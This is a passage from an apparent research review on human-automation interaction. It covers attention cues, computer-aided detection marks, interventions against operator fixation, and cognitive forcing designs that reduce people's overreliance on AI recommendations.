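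Twelve new participants then worked with eight robots in three versions of the system:

- In the *manual* version, they chose each robot themselves.
- In the *guided* version, the software highlighted the robots it recommended, but people could choose any robot.
- In the *automatic* version, they clicked on "Next" and the software chose.

Scores did not differ significantly between the three versions. The test was weak because it had only 12 people, and because the reported analysis treated their 36 missions as if 36 different people had carried them out, which usually makes a real difference harder to detect. Still, the automatic version had the lowest scores, so there was no sign of the gain the model had predicted.

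One reason was that people took about 1.6 seconds longer to deal with a robot in the automatic version than in the manual one. Because they hadn't chosen the robot, they sometimes had to work out its situation first. A pilot who follows a cue to an unfamiliar page of data might lose time in the same way, so it may help if cues show why to look as well as where.

The model was also fragile. Between the two experiments, a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive, and the average time for one of the operator's tasks fell from 20 seconds to 15. The original predictions no longer held, so the researchers had to put the new times into the model before they could test it fairly.

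Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide operators' attention and not dictate it. They base this more on the model's weaknesses and participants' preferences than on the scores, which don't establish it. Eight of the 12 participants liked the guided version best, and eight liked the automatic one least, although it gave them the lowest workload. Several said the highlights drew their attention to a robot they might otherwise have missed.

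Participants did not follow the highlights closely. In the manual version, their choices matched the software's recommendations about 50% of the time, compared with 30% for random choices. In the guided version, this rose only to about 60%. Nine of the 12 thought the recommendations were not ideal or not important. This scepticism may have protected them from bad advice but also made good advice less helpful.

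A bad cue did little damage in this task. Helping the wrong robot wasted a few seconds, and the other robots stayed on the list, just as the other contacts stay on the Navy's priority list. The risk is greater when operators have to search for things that are not on any list.

### Why a cue can hide something more important

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a standard formula for how long a search takes. If people check objects one at a time until they find the target, the average time is

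*a* + *nT* / 2

where *n* is the number of other objects, *T* is the time needed to inspect and reject one of them, and *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The division by two is there because people find the target, on average, after inspecting half of the other objects. With a perfect cue, they inspect only the object it indicates, and the time falls to *a* + *T*.

In an earlier experiment, the same laboratory put *a* at 4.6 seconds and *T* at 0.29 seconds. With these values, a search among 37 other objects would take about 10 seconds unaided and about 4.9 seconds with a cue.

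Cues save search time entirely by letting people skip objects. Without a cue, a person who checks objects in random order has an even chance of finding any other given object before the target. That chance falls almost to zero if the person goes straight to the cued object, unless the other object is nearby or stands out. If the other object matters more than the target, the cue makes a serious mistake more likely, even though it marks the target correctly.

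Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested this with 16 people, half of them Army personnel. Participants wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display and searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room. For every tank and half of the mines, the display showed an arrow pointing towards the target, then a marker when the target came into view. The soldiers and the remaining mines had no cue.

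In one trial out of ten, a nuclear device also appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or soldier. It never had a cue, but it stood out from the background more than the other targets did, and the researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

The cues were always correct, and people found cued mines much faster than uncued ones. But they reported the nuclear device in only 53% of trials when it appeared near a cued tank, compared with 72% when it appeared near an uncued soldier.

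The design leaves some doubt about how the cue caused the extra misses. A trial ended as soon as the participant reported something, so a cue that led quickly to the tank left less time to come across the device. When people reported the device near a cued tank, they did so faster than when it was near a soldier, which suggests that they either noticed it early or reported the tank and never saw it. The extra misses may therefore have come largely from stopping the search early. That would still matter in a workplace where people move on after finding what they were sent to find, but it might matter less where they have to keep looking.

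The comparison also involved two different objects, since the cued one was always a tank and the uncued one always a soldier. Even without a cue, participants missed more than a quarter of the devices, although they found nearly all of the tanks and soldiers. They rarely encountered a device and so did not expect one. Similarly, an operator who relies on a decision aid that is nearly always right rarely sees it make a mistake and so is unlikely to expect one.

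Yeh and colleagues also compared symbols attached to the scene, which moved as people turned their heads, with symbols fixed in one place on the display. People found more of the devices when the symbols were attached to the scene, but the difference was statistically significant only for devices near soldiers when there was no cue. This result is therefore weak evidence that a better-placed arrow prevents the harm.

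A later experiment by Yeh and others, described by Warden and colleagues, points the other way. Soldiers received cues that were right 85% of the time, either on a handheld display or as an arrow on a head-mounted one. The arrow helped more than the handheld cue when it was right, but caused more trouble when it pointed to a non-target.

Warden and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their own experiment, in which 56 people searched for one of 48 objects around a room. Some saw an arrow pointing to the target, some a small map marking its position, and some a picture of it that stayed in view. The cue was always correct for one group and wrong in 17% of trials for another. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture, but when the cues were wrong, people blindly followed the most effective one more often.

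The picture was a poor guide to location. In the laboratory's earlier experiment, where every cue was correct, it saved only about one second, compared with five for the arrow and four for the map. But it let people compare the object in front of them with their target, while those with an arrow or a map had to rely on memory. Showing the picture alongside the arrow might keep most of the speed and make a wrong cue easier to catch, but it would add clutter. The combination would not help people find an important object that had no cue, because they would still have no reason to look there.

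### Computer marks on medical images

Radiologists face a similar problem when software marks places on an X-ray or scan that might show disease. In *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eye movements of 47 untrained people as they searched for a target hidden in visual noise. For some of them, software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors (similar-looking objects that were not targets).

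In the first of two experiments, the marks showed where a target might be. People with marks did better overall, but they looked at less of the image and missed unmarked targets more often than people without marks missed comparable ones. In the second experiment, the marks gave information about what an object was. People again looked at less of the image, but they did not miss significantly more of the unmarked targets, and the marks did not improve their overall performance. So reduced scanning is a warning sign, but it doesn't always lead to more misses.

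An overall score can hide a large loss on the unmarked targets. Suppose a reader finds 80% of cancers unaided. Software then marks 75% of them, and the reader finds 95% of those with marks, which is about 71% of all the cancers. If the reader also finds 35% of the unmarked cancers, the total is still 80%, even though the reader now misses 65% of the unmarked cancers instead of 20%. Researchers who test such software need to report results for unmarked cases separately, particularly if the software tends to miss the same kind of cancer each time.

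The participants in this experiment were not radiologists, who have learned where disease is likely to appear and might search more thoroughly. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time for polyp detection and eye gaze*, Troya and colleagues (2022) studied 21 people with varying experience of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They watched 29 video clips with and without software that marked polyps, growths that can become cancerous.

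| Who detected the polyp | Median time |
|---|---|
| Software | 1.16 seconds |
| Participants without marks | 2.97 seconds |
| Participants with marks | 2.90 seconds |

The software was much faster than the participants, but it barely sped them up. With the marks, their eyes travelled less distance across the screen, and they mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often. The shorter distance suggests they searched less of the picture, though it could also mean they searched more efficiently. The participants watched recorded clips, but in a real examination the doctor also steers the camera, so a narrower search could affect which parts of the bowel appear on the screen.

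### Marks that appear only on request

Hiding marks until the reader has searched can keep them from shortening the search. Hupse and colleagues (2013) tested this on breast X-rays in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*. Readers could query a suspicious spot, and the software would then show whether it had marked that spot and its suspicion rating. Readers detected cancerous masses better with this system than without help, whereas conventional marks, which showed every spot the software rated suspicious, brought no significant improvement.

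This method makes readers choose where to look, so an unmarked area has the same chance of attention as a marked one. But readers can query only the spots they have noticed, so if they overlook a tumour completely, the software's correct mark stays hidden. The method therefore helps readers interpret what they see more than it helps them find what they have missed.

### A tool that narrows the search on purpose

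Lindvall and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach with a tool for pathologists examining tissue images for tumours. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the tool leads the pathologist to regions that might contain a tumour but doesn't show whether it has classified them as tumour or how confident it is, so the pathologist has to judge each region without a suggested diagnosis.

The designers also chose an unusual threshold for the software, one that favours high *sensitivity* (the proportion of cancers that the software marks) over the highest overall accuracy. Higher sensitivity usually means lower *specificity* (the proportion of healthy cases that the software leaves unmarked). If the pathologist finds no tumour in any of the suggested regions, the high sensitivity is a reason to believe that the rest of the image doesn't contain one either.

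An example shows why this threshold makes sense. Two hypothetical detectors examine 1,000 slides, 10% of which contain cancer. The *cautious detector* has 98% sensitivity and 60% specificity, while the *selective detector* has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Cautious detector | Selective detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous slides marked | 98 | 85 |
| Cancerous slides left unmarked | 2 | 15 |
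| Healthy slides marked | 360 | 45 |
| Healthy slides left unmarked | 540 | 855 |
| Cancer among unmarked slides | 2 of 542 (0.4%) | 15 of 870 (1.7%) |

A pathologist who wants to spend less time on unmarked slides is safer with the cautious detector, even though it classifies only 638 slides correctly and the selective one classifies 940. A buyer who compared their accuracy would choose the selective detector, but its unmarked slides are more than four times as likely to contain cancer. Most of the cautious detector's mistakes are false alarms, which the pathologist can correct. The cautious detector does take more of the pathologist's time, because it marks 458 slides for closer examination and the selective one marks 130.

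In general, if *p* is the proportion of slides with cancer, the proportion of cancer among the unmarked slides is

*p* × (1 − sensitivity) / [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

This calculation gives the pathologist a reason to scan unmarked slides less thoroughly. Participants in the terrain experiment had no such reason, because the arrow gave no information about whether a nuclear device was nearby. A pathology detector likewise gives no information about anything it was not built to find. If it detects only tumours, an unmarked slide may still show an infection, and the pathologist has to search for infections as thoroughly as before.

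The calculation also depends on accurate error rates. Suppose a laboratory changes the way it stains its slides, and the cautious detector's sensitivity falls from 98% to 90%. The proportion of cancer among its unmarked slides rises from 0.4% to 1.8%, slightly higher than with the selective detector. The staff would be unlikely to notice, because the number of marked slides would fall only from 458 to 450. The proportion also depends on how common cancer is among the patients. At a hospital where 30% of slides contain cancer, 1.4% of the cautious detector's unmarked slides would contain cancer even with unchanged sensitivity and specificity.

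Less scanning also makes such a decline harder to discover, because people are no longer looking where the missed cancers are. A laboratory could check for a decline by having pathologists fully examine a random sample of unmarked slides. In a sample of 500, they should find about two cancers if the detector's sensitivity is still 98%, and about nine if it has fallen to 90%.

Counting by slide can still overstate how well the detector works. If it marks a harmless region on a cancerous slide and misses the tumour elsewhere, the slide counts as correctly marked. But a pathologist who looks only at the marked region will find nothing wrong and may clear the patient. The designer of a tool that leads people from region to region therefore needs to know how often it marks the tumour itself.

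## Interrupting fixation and restoring the wider picture

An attention cue works only if the operator notices it and then looks away from the current task, and someone absorbed in one problem may do neither. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* describes an experiment in which people guided simulated aircraft while listening for alarms. They missed 2% of the alarms when they only had to listen, 29% when the guiding was easy, and 46% when it was demanding.

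Researchers have tested three ways to bring such an operator back to the whole situation:

| Technique | Trigger | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Removing what holds attention | A fault that the software has detected | The view disappears, and a message about the fault takes its place |
| Logging changes | Each change that the software detects | A list of changes to read after an interruption |
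| Handing back a task | A set time, or a lapse in monitoring | An automated task that now needs manual control |

### Removing what holds attention

If fixated operators neglect alarms, adding another alarm is unlikely to help them. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) explain why using Posner and Dehaene's theory that people move their attention by disengaging from one thing, shifting to another and engaging with it. An alarm gives operators something new to engage with but doesn't help them disengage. Making the alarm more conspicuous may not solve this, and in *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase*, Einhäuser, Neubert and colleagues (2024) found that it can even slow people's reactions. Dehais and colleagues instead designed a *cognitive countermeasure*, which briefly removes the information the operator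 is concentrating on and replaces it with a message about the neglected problem.

They tested it on 23 French defence staff who operated a real robot vehicle from a closed room. The robot drove itself to a search area, where the participant took over with a joystick to read the short messages on two sides of a metal target. During this task the experimenters triggered a low-battery fault, and the robot began to drive itself back to base. Participants had learned beforehand that they should let it return.

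The battery icon turned orange above a warning, the control-mode indicator flashed twice, and the mission status became "Back to base". For 11 of the participants, the robot also stopped and the camera picture vanished for one second. An explanation of the robot's behaviour then appeared in that space for three seconds and stayed on top of the restored picture for three more.

| | No countermeasure (12 people) | Countermeasure (11 people) |
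|---|---|---|
| Noticed the low battery | 4 | 11 |
| Let the robot return | 4 | 10 |
| Time spent looking at the camera picture after the fault | 91% | 60% |

Nine people persisted, eight of them without the countermeasure. Those eight said that the robot's behaviour surprised them but that they had noticed none of the three signs. If the countermeasure had made no difference, there would have been less than a 1% chance of random assignment putting at most one of the nine in the group that received it.

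The countermeasure combined several changes, so the explanation in the middle of the screen might have worked without the blank picture. The best evidence that removing the picture had its own effect comes from the first second, before the explanation appeared. Nine of the 11 people looked away from the blank area, five to the battery gauge, three to the mission status and one to the map. But they had just learned to diagnose faults from this screen, so they may have taken the blank picture for a fault and looked for its cause. Operators who had seen the picture vanish many times might wait for it to come back.

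The one person in the countermeasure group who carried on had seen the warning but believed the battery would last. In an earlier flight-simulator experiment that Dehais and colleagues cite, 2 of 13 pilots continued a landing after a countermeasure made them aware of the danger. Removing the picture can help operators notice a warning, but they may still dismiss it.

Hiding information can also be dangerous. Dehais and colleagues regard the technique as a last option for hazards such as an imminent collision, when ordinary alerts have failed. Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues measured how much alerts disrupted the operator's main task in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* (2014). Their 30 participants, mostly engineers who knew air traffic control well, guided one aircraft along a route and clicked on other aircraft when an alert appeared. One design, modelled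 on the technique, darkened the rest of the screen and made the aircraft's symbol vibrate. Another surrounded the aircraft's label with pulsing yellow chevrons.

Participants missed 21 of 240 alerts that used the blinking red text then in service, but none with the darkened screen or the chevrons. They guided their own aircraft less accurately with the darkened screen than with the chevrons, and some complained that it made the task hard to resume. The chevrons, a better ordinary alert, were therefore detected just as reliably and disrupted the task less. However, participants received an alert about every 30 seconds and had instructions to put alerts first, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone who was deeply fixated and not expecting an alert would notice the chevrons.

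The removal can also be much smaller. The review *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* cites four studies as evidence that removing information from one part of the screen for about 200 milliseconds is effective.

In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) tested a flash that left everything on the screen visible. Whenever the system warned that aircraft were too close together, a transparent orange-red layer covered the whole screen for 300 milliseconds. Twenty-two experienced air traffic controllers worked through two demanding 15-minute scenarios, one with the flash and one without, each with six warnings. The controllers detected 69.4% of the warnings with the flash and 57.9% without it, and their average response time was 6.4 seconds with the flash and 9.7 without. The flash had no significant effect on how well they guided their aircraft.

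The researchers had deliberately not told the controllers about the flash. The half who worked out what it meant detected 91.7% of the warnings in that scenario. The others, who took it for a technical fault or an attempt to stress them, detected only 47.0% and gained nothing from the flash. Saint-Lot and colleagues conclude that controllers would need training.

Training would probably help, but by less than this gap suggests. A controller who spotted a warning just after a flash was more likely to connect the two, so spotting warnings may partly explain why some controllers understood the flash. Those who understood it were also faster across both scenarios combined, so they may have been better at noticing warnings anyway.

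### Rebuilding the picture after an interruption

Operators who return from an interruption can see the current situation on the screen, but they have to work out what has changed. St. John and Smallman (2006) explain in *Getting Back Up to Speed* that this is hard because people store few details of a scene, so they have little to compare the new one with. On a radar screen full of similar symbols, operators also have to decide which aircraft is the one they remember in a different position.

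The two researchers developed a tool called CHEX, short for Change History Explicit, which keeps a log of changes beside the map. Each row gives the time, the aircraft's number and what changed, such as a sudden descent. When the user selects a row, the aircraft lights up on the map.

St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, compared CHEX with other tools. Their 35 participants watched about 50 aircraft around a warship and reported significant changes. Five times in each 15-minute scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. One group had no aid. Another could replay events at 20 times normal speed, from the start of the last interruption to the present. A third had the same replay with a red triangle on each aircraft that had changed. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Improving Recovery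 from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, give the detection rates:

| Aid | Changes detected |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Replay | 60% |
| Replay with changes marked | Almost 80% |
| CHEX | 100% |

People with CHEX also reported changes 57% faster than people with no aid. Plain replay could make people slower than no aid, because they had to watch the recording and still spot the change themselves. Five minutes after an interruption began, a replay took 15 seconds, and the user was not watching the live situation during that time. Yet people used plain replay about 30 times per scenario and showed no sign of giving it up.

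A fifth group had the red triangles on the live map without the replay. They missed few changes but made more wrong reports than any other group, because the triangles showed only which aircraft had changed and the group often guessed how.

The score for CHEX was perfect partly because the log listed the very changes that participants had to report, so they could simply work down the table. The experiment is strong evidence that people are poor at spotting changes unaided, but it doesn't show what happens when the log is incomplete. If a plant's log recorded valve movements but not a slow rise in temperature, a controller returning from a break might read it and conclude that all was well.

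The participants also had no other task. *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) examined whether such a tool has drawbacks when people have more to do. Sixty-two students defended a simulated warship by classifying each aircraft, judging how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and firing missiles at them. One group had a change table based on CHEX, another had a timeline of when each aircraft would reach the ship, and a third had no aid. In half of the four-minute scenarios, questions about the mission replaced the display for 24 seconds.

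| After the interruption | No aid | Change table | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | 2.1 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Gaze shifts between parts of the screen in the first 3 seconds | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Time spent looking at the aid in the first 40 seconds | – | 5% | 7% |

Both aids slowed the return to work. People with the timeline also destroyed hostile aircraft significantly later than people with no aid. People with the change table tended to be later too, but not significantly. Participants hardly looked at either aid, so reading time can't explain much of the delay. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to look at an extra display is a burden, and that overloaded participants then concentrated on the centre of the radar. Those with the change table did report a higher mental load than those with no aid.

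However, the change table had little chance to be useful in this experiment. To isolate the effect of breaking people's concentration, the researchers made sure no aircraft became hostile during the interruption or in the 20 seconds before and after it. The table therefore had no new threat to show when it should have helped most. It also listed trivial changes along with important ones.

The two research groups give conflicting advice about what to show operators just after an interruption. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest hiding the aid at first, when the workload is highest, and bringing it back gradually. St. John and Smallman think that returning operators may need immediate access to what they missed, even if it clutters the screen. In another of their experiments, people supervising a mission did better when new messages appeared directly on the map than when they had to open them.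 The better choice probably depends on how much is likely to have changed. After a 24-second distraction in a quiet period, a log may get in the way, but after ten minutes away from a busy control room, the operator may have no other quick way to catch up.

### Handing a task back for a while

Change logs and countermeasures depend on software to detect the problem. Handing a task back to the operator makes them look at the raw data again, even if the software has found nothing wrong.

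Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether briefly doing an automated task by hand improves people's later monitoring of the automation. In three 30-minute flight simulation sessions, participants kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel while automation looked after the engine instruments, which they were supposed to monitor for failures. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. Both methods improved monitoring after the automation resumed the task.

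Ten minutes out of 90 is a small amount of time, but it isn't clear what participants gained from it. They may have relearned which readings mattered, recovered from boredom or remembered that the automation could fail. A much shorter spell of manual work might be enough if they only needed a reminder, but might not be if they needed the practice.

An earlier study supports the result, but it has two of the same authors, so it is not an independent replication. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) found that short shifts between automatic and manual control helped 24 people who were not pilots, with no visible ill effect when they returned to manual control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, cite several other studies in which *adaptive automation*, where the machine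 does more or less of the work as conditions change, improved performance or awareness. But the term also covers systems that take work away from busy operators, which is nearly the opposite of handing work back to them.

Outside the laboratory, switching control may itself cause problems. According to *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013), the burden of taking over, giving up and resuming control makes repeated switching a problem in the long term. A participant may lose little by taking back a simple simulated task, but a controller who takes over a chemical process has to find out what the automation has been doing and could make a mistake before fully understanding the situation.

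### How often to check

If an operator checks a source every *T* seconds and changes happen at random moments, a change is equally likely to occur at any point between two checks, so the operator sees it after *T*/2 seconds on average and *T* seconds at most. A controller who looks at a tank gauge every four minutes will learn of a leak an average of two minutes after it starts, and at most four minutes after.

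One argument for a timed prompt is that uneven checking lengthens the average delay in noticing a change. If the gaps between checks alternate between one and three minutes, perhaps because the controller is sometimes busy, the average gap is two minutes, but a change is three times as likely to fall in a long gap as in a short one. The average delay is therefore a quarter of 30 seconds plus three quarters of 90 seconds, or 75 seconds, compared with 60 for checks every two minutes.

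The calculation also assumes that every check reveals the change. If the operator spots it with probability *q* at each check, the average delay becomes

*T* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

If operators check every two minutes and have a 60% chance of spotting a change each time, the average delay before they notice it is 140 seconds. Making changes easier to see can therefore shorten this delay as much as checking more often, without adding interruptions.

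More frequent checks reduce the delay but take time from other work. Let *c* be the working time lost to each check, *λ* the average number of changes per second, and *d* the harm done by each second of delay, measured in seconds of lost work. The total cost per second is then

*c*/*T* + *λdT*/2

and it is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / *λd*)

Suppose a check costs a plant controller 20 seconds, ten to read the instruments and ten to get back up to speed. Important changes occur twice an hour, and each second of delay does as much harm as losing five seconds of work. The best interval is two minutes:

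| Interval between checks | Average delay | Work lost to checks, per hour | Harm from delay, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 25 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 50 minutes | 52 minutes |

Because of the square root, a source that changes four times as often needs checking only twice as often. The formula also shows why a single timer for all instruments would be wasteful, since a fuel gauge and a weather report change at different rates, and reading one late does more harm than reading the other late.

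*c* is the hardest number to estimate. In the warship experiment, people made decisions more slowly for the first 20 seconds after the 24-second interruption, and Hodgetts and colleagues conclude that a full recovery can take up to a minute. If a prompted check were equally disruptive, an operator who received a prompt every minute would hardly ever work with full concentration. A glance at a gauge should be less disruptive, but halving the length of an interruption may not halve its after-effect. *Measuring the after effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) compared interruptions of different lengths and found that in a monitoring task, the after-effect did not grow in proportion to the length. People may lose track of the situation once an interruption exceeds a certain length, which may be shorter in faster-changing tasks.

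### Timers, events and gaze

Cummings and colleagues give the example of automation that switches off for a set period once an hour, so that the operator has to take over. This fixed interval is simple and predictable, but the automation may switch off while the operator is dealing with an emergency.

An event trigger, such as a low battery, interrupts only when there is something to see, and does so almost without delay. But Cummings and colleagues warn that designers have to choose the events in advance, so the trigger will probably handle unexpected situations badly. This is a serious weakness when the goal is to prevent overreliance. If the decision aid and the trigger use the same data, a false reading that leads to a wrong recommendation can also keep the trigger from firing. A timer still works in that case if the operator checks a source with independent data.

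Eye tracking might show when someone has become fixated and on which part of the screen. Dehais and colleagues suggest using it to decide when and where to remove information, and Saint-Lot and colleagues also consider it promising. In both groups' experiments, however, the fault or the warning itself triggered the intervention.

*Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy* quotes a definition of fixation as attention that stays in one place for longer than is optimal, given the expected consequences of neglecting everything else. An eye tracker can measure how long someone looks at one place, but not whether that is too long. In the robot experiment, both groups looked more and more at the camera picture before the battery failed, as their task required, so a trigger based only on gaze could have interrupted them when they were doing their job properly.

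Heart rate has similar problems. After the battery failed, heart rate rose an average of 11.5 beats per minute above resting without the countermeasure and 1.6 with it. But Dehais and colleagues consider it a poor live trigger because emotion also affects it and people differ widely.

It seems more promising to have software wait a few seconds after a fault and remove the picture only if the operator has not looked at the warning. In the robot experiment, this might have avoided interrupting the four people who quickly noticed the low battery on their own. It would fail with operators who looked at the warning without taking it in, as some participants in the space-capsule experiment did with their readings.

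### Using these techniques with an AI recommendation

None of these experiments put an AI recommendation on the screen. In the robot experiment, the machine took an action that participants had to understand. The flash, the chevrons and the change logs drew attention to events. The 1996 experiment on handing back a task comes closest to the problem of overreliance, because participants relied on automation and had to catch its failures, but they had no advice to judge.

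If a pilot was fixated on a recommended airport, the software could briefly hide the recommendation and show a notice that the runway was closed. But if the software had information about the closure and could assess its importance, it should already have withdrawn the recommendation. Hiding the recommendation makes more sense when a separate system detects the conflict, or when conditions change after the pilot has accepted the advice.

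A change log would require less of the software. It could list everything that had changed since the aid calculated its recommendation, such as a new weather report or a drop in fuel, without determining whether the advice was now wrong. The pilot would see which inputs were out of date, but not which had been wrong from the start.

The equivalent of handing back a task would be to have pilots plan some diversions without a recommendation. They might find errors that no software had detected, and they would stay familiar with the notices and weather reports. This would be safer on a training flight than in a real emergency, when a pilot without the aid might take longer to find a suitable airport.

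## Giving support before, with or after the operator's own judgement

A designer can change when the software's help arrives, instead of withholding it on some flights, so that operators start thinking about the situation before they see an answer.

In *forward reasoning*, a person starts from the situation, works out the options and decides. In *backward reasoning*, the person starts from a proposed decision and looks for reasons to accept or reject it. Suppose an aid recommends the nearest airport. A pilot who reasons backward checks that airport's runway, current weather and fuel figures, finds nothing wrong and accepts the recommendation. A pilot who has been following a storm for the past half hour may reject it at once, because the storm will reach the airport before the plane does.

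*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a recommendation acts as an *anchor*. People start from the first answer they encounter and adjust away from it with effort, and they may stop adjusting too early if short of time.

Asking operators to decide first could make them anchor on their own answer instead of the machine's advice, and their answer may be wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding an AI system's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or reinforce a mistaken first estimate.

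### Software that comments on the operator's work

*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) describes software that lets the user propose a solution first. An ordinary expert system takes a description of a problem and returns a solution. A *critiquing system*, or critic, also takes the user's full or partial solution and returns comments on it. This is meant to help with two difficulties of expert systems. They are *brittle*, meaning they fail on problems their designers did not foresee, and they leave users to accept or reject a solution that they had no part in working out and may not understand.

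A critic can work in two ways. A *differential* critic solves the problem itself and comments where the user's solution differs from its own. Its solution is a hidden recommendation, which the user may be able to guess from the comments. An *analytical* critic checks the user's solution against rules, such as a minimum amount of fuel on landing. It doesn't need a complete solution of its own, so it can be useful even where nobody could program one.

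Blood banks provided an early test. Before a transfusion, a technologist may have to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack donated red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's plasma with sample cells that carry known markers and notes which samples react. If a sample doesn't react, the technologist can usually rule out antibodies to the markers it carries. But weak reactions and combinations of antibodies make mistakes easy.

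*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020, first printed in 1996) compared two roles for software in a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. One design completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. The other monitored technologists as they did the analysis themselves and criticised their work along the way. The first design led to 29% more errors than the second.

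That comparison doesn't show whether the critic was better than no software, but Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested this in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*. Over four cases, technologists with a critic misdiagnosed less often than technologists without decision support, and a difference that large would arise by chance fewer than five times in a million.

Overall error rates can still hide what happens in cases that the software handles badly. A technologist who has done the analysis has an answer to fall back on, unlike one who has only seen the software's answer. But a program that critiques the analysis shows no warning both when it finds no error and when it lacks the knowledge to find one, and the technologist may take the lack of a warning as approval.

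Operators also have to judge the critic's objections. Suppose a technologist gets 90 out of 100 cases right, and the critic objects to seven of the ten wrong answers and nine of the right ones. A technologist who accepted every objection would correct seven mistakes but spoil nine right answers, leaving 88 right, slightly fewer than without the critic. One who re-examined the evidence each time and always judged the objection correctly would get 97 right. The critic therefore works best as a cue to look again at a particular part of the analysis.

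### Making people decide first, or wait

*Cognitive forcing* interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision, so unlike a critic, it does not need to be able to follow the operator's work. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives as examples checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a requirement to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

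Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI system recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants worked without it, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The researchers also tested three forcing designs:

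- In the *on demand* design, people had to click on a button to see the suggestion.
- In the *update* design, they made a decision first and could change it after seeing the suggestion.
- In the *wait* design, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

The table shows how people did at choosing the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
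|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing prevented about a quarter of the overreliance. But when the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people without AI.

Forcing also did not significantly improve overall accuracy. People were right 19 percentage points more often on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, which should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% with immediate suggestions. This rough estimate suggests that forcing made people miss some good advice as well as reject some bad advice. Forcing would be worth using where following bad advice does more harm than missing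 good advice.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting or asking.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes the most effective forcing designs as often frustrating, complex or cumbersome for users. The ratings in the 2021 experiment were milder. On a five-point scale, people rated the system's complexity at 2.95 with forcing and 2.64 with immediate suggestions. They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. But each participant used a design for only 13 questions, and a delay that is tolerable for a few minutes could be much more irritating over years of shifts.

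The benefit also depended on *need for cognition*, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait got the whole answer right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For people low in it, the figures were 6% and 3%, not a significant difference. But forcing helped both groups identify the right ingredient to remove.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Swaroop and colleagues also cite the concern that experts who have put time and effort into their own decision may pay less attention to advice that comes afterwards, which would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

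*AI Watchdog* also describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. An integrated display makes checking quicker, so forcing may work better with one.

### Two judgements made separately

Deciding first protects the operator's judgement from the software's influence, but the software's answer may change if it is given the operator's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that doctors' input could make an AI system's recommendations better or worse. If a doctor enters a mistaken diagnosis and the system supports it, that support is not an independent check.

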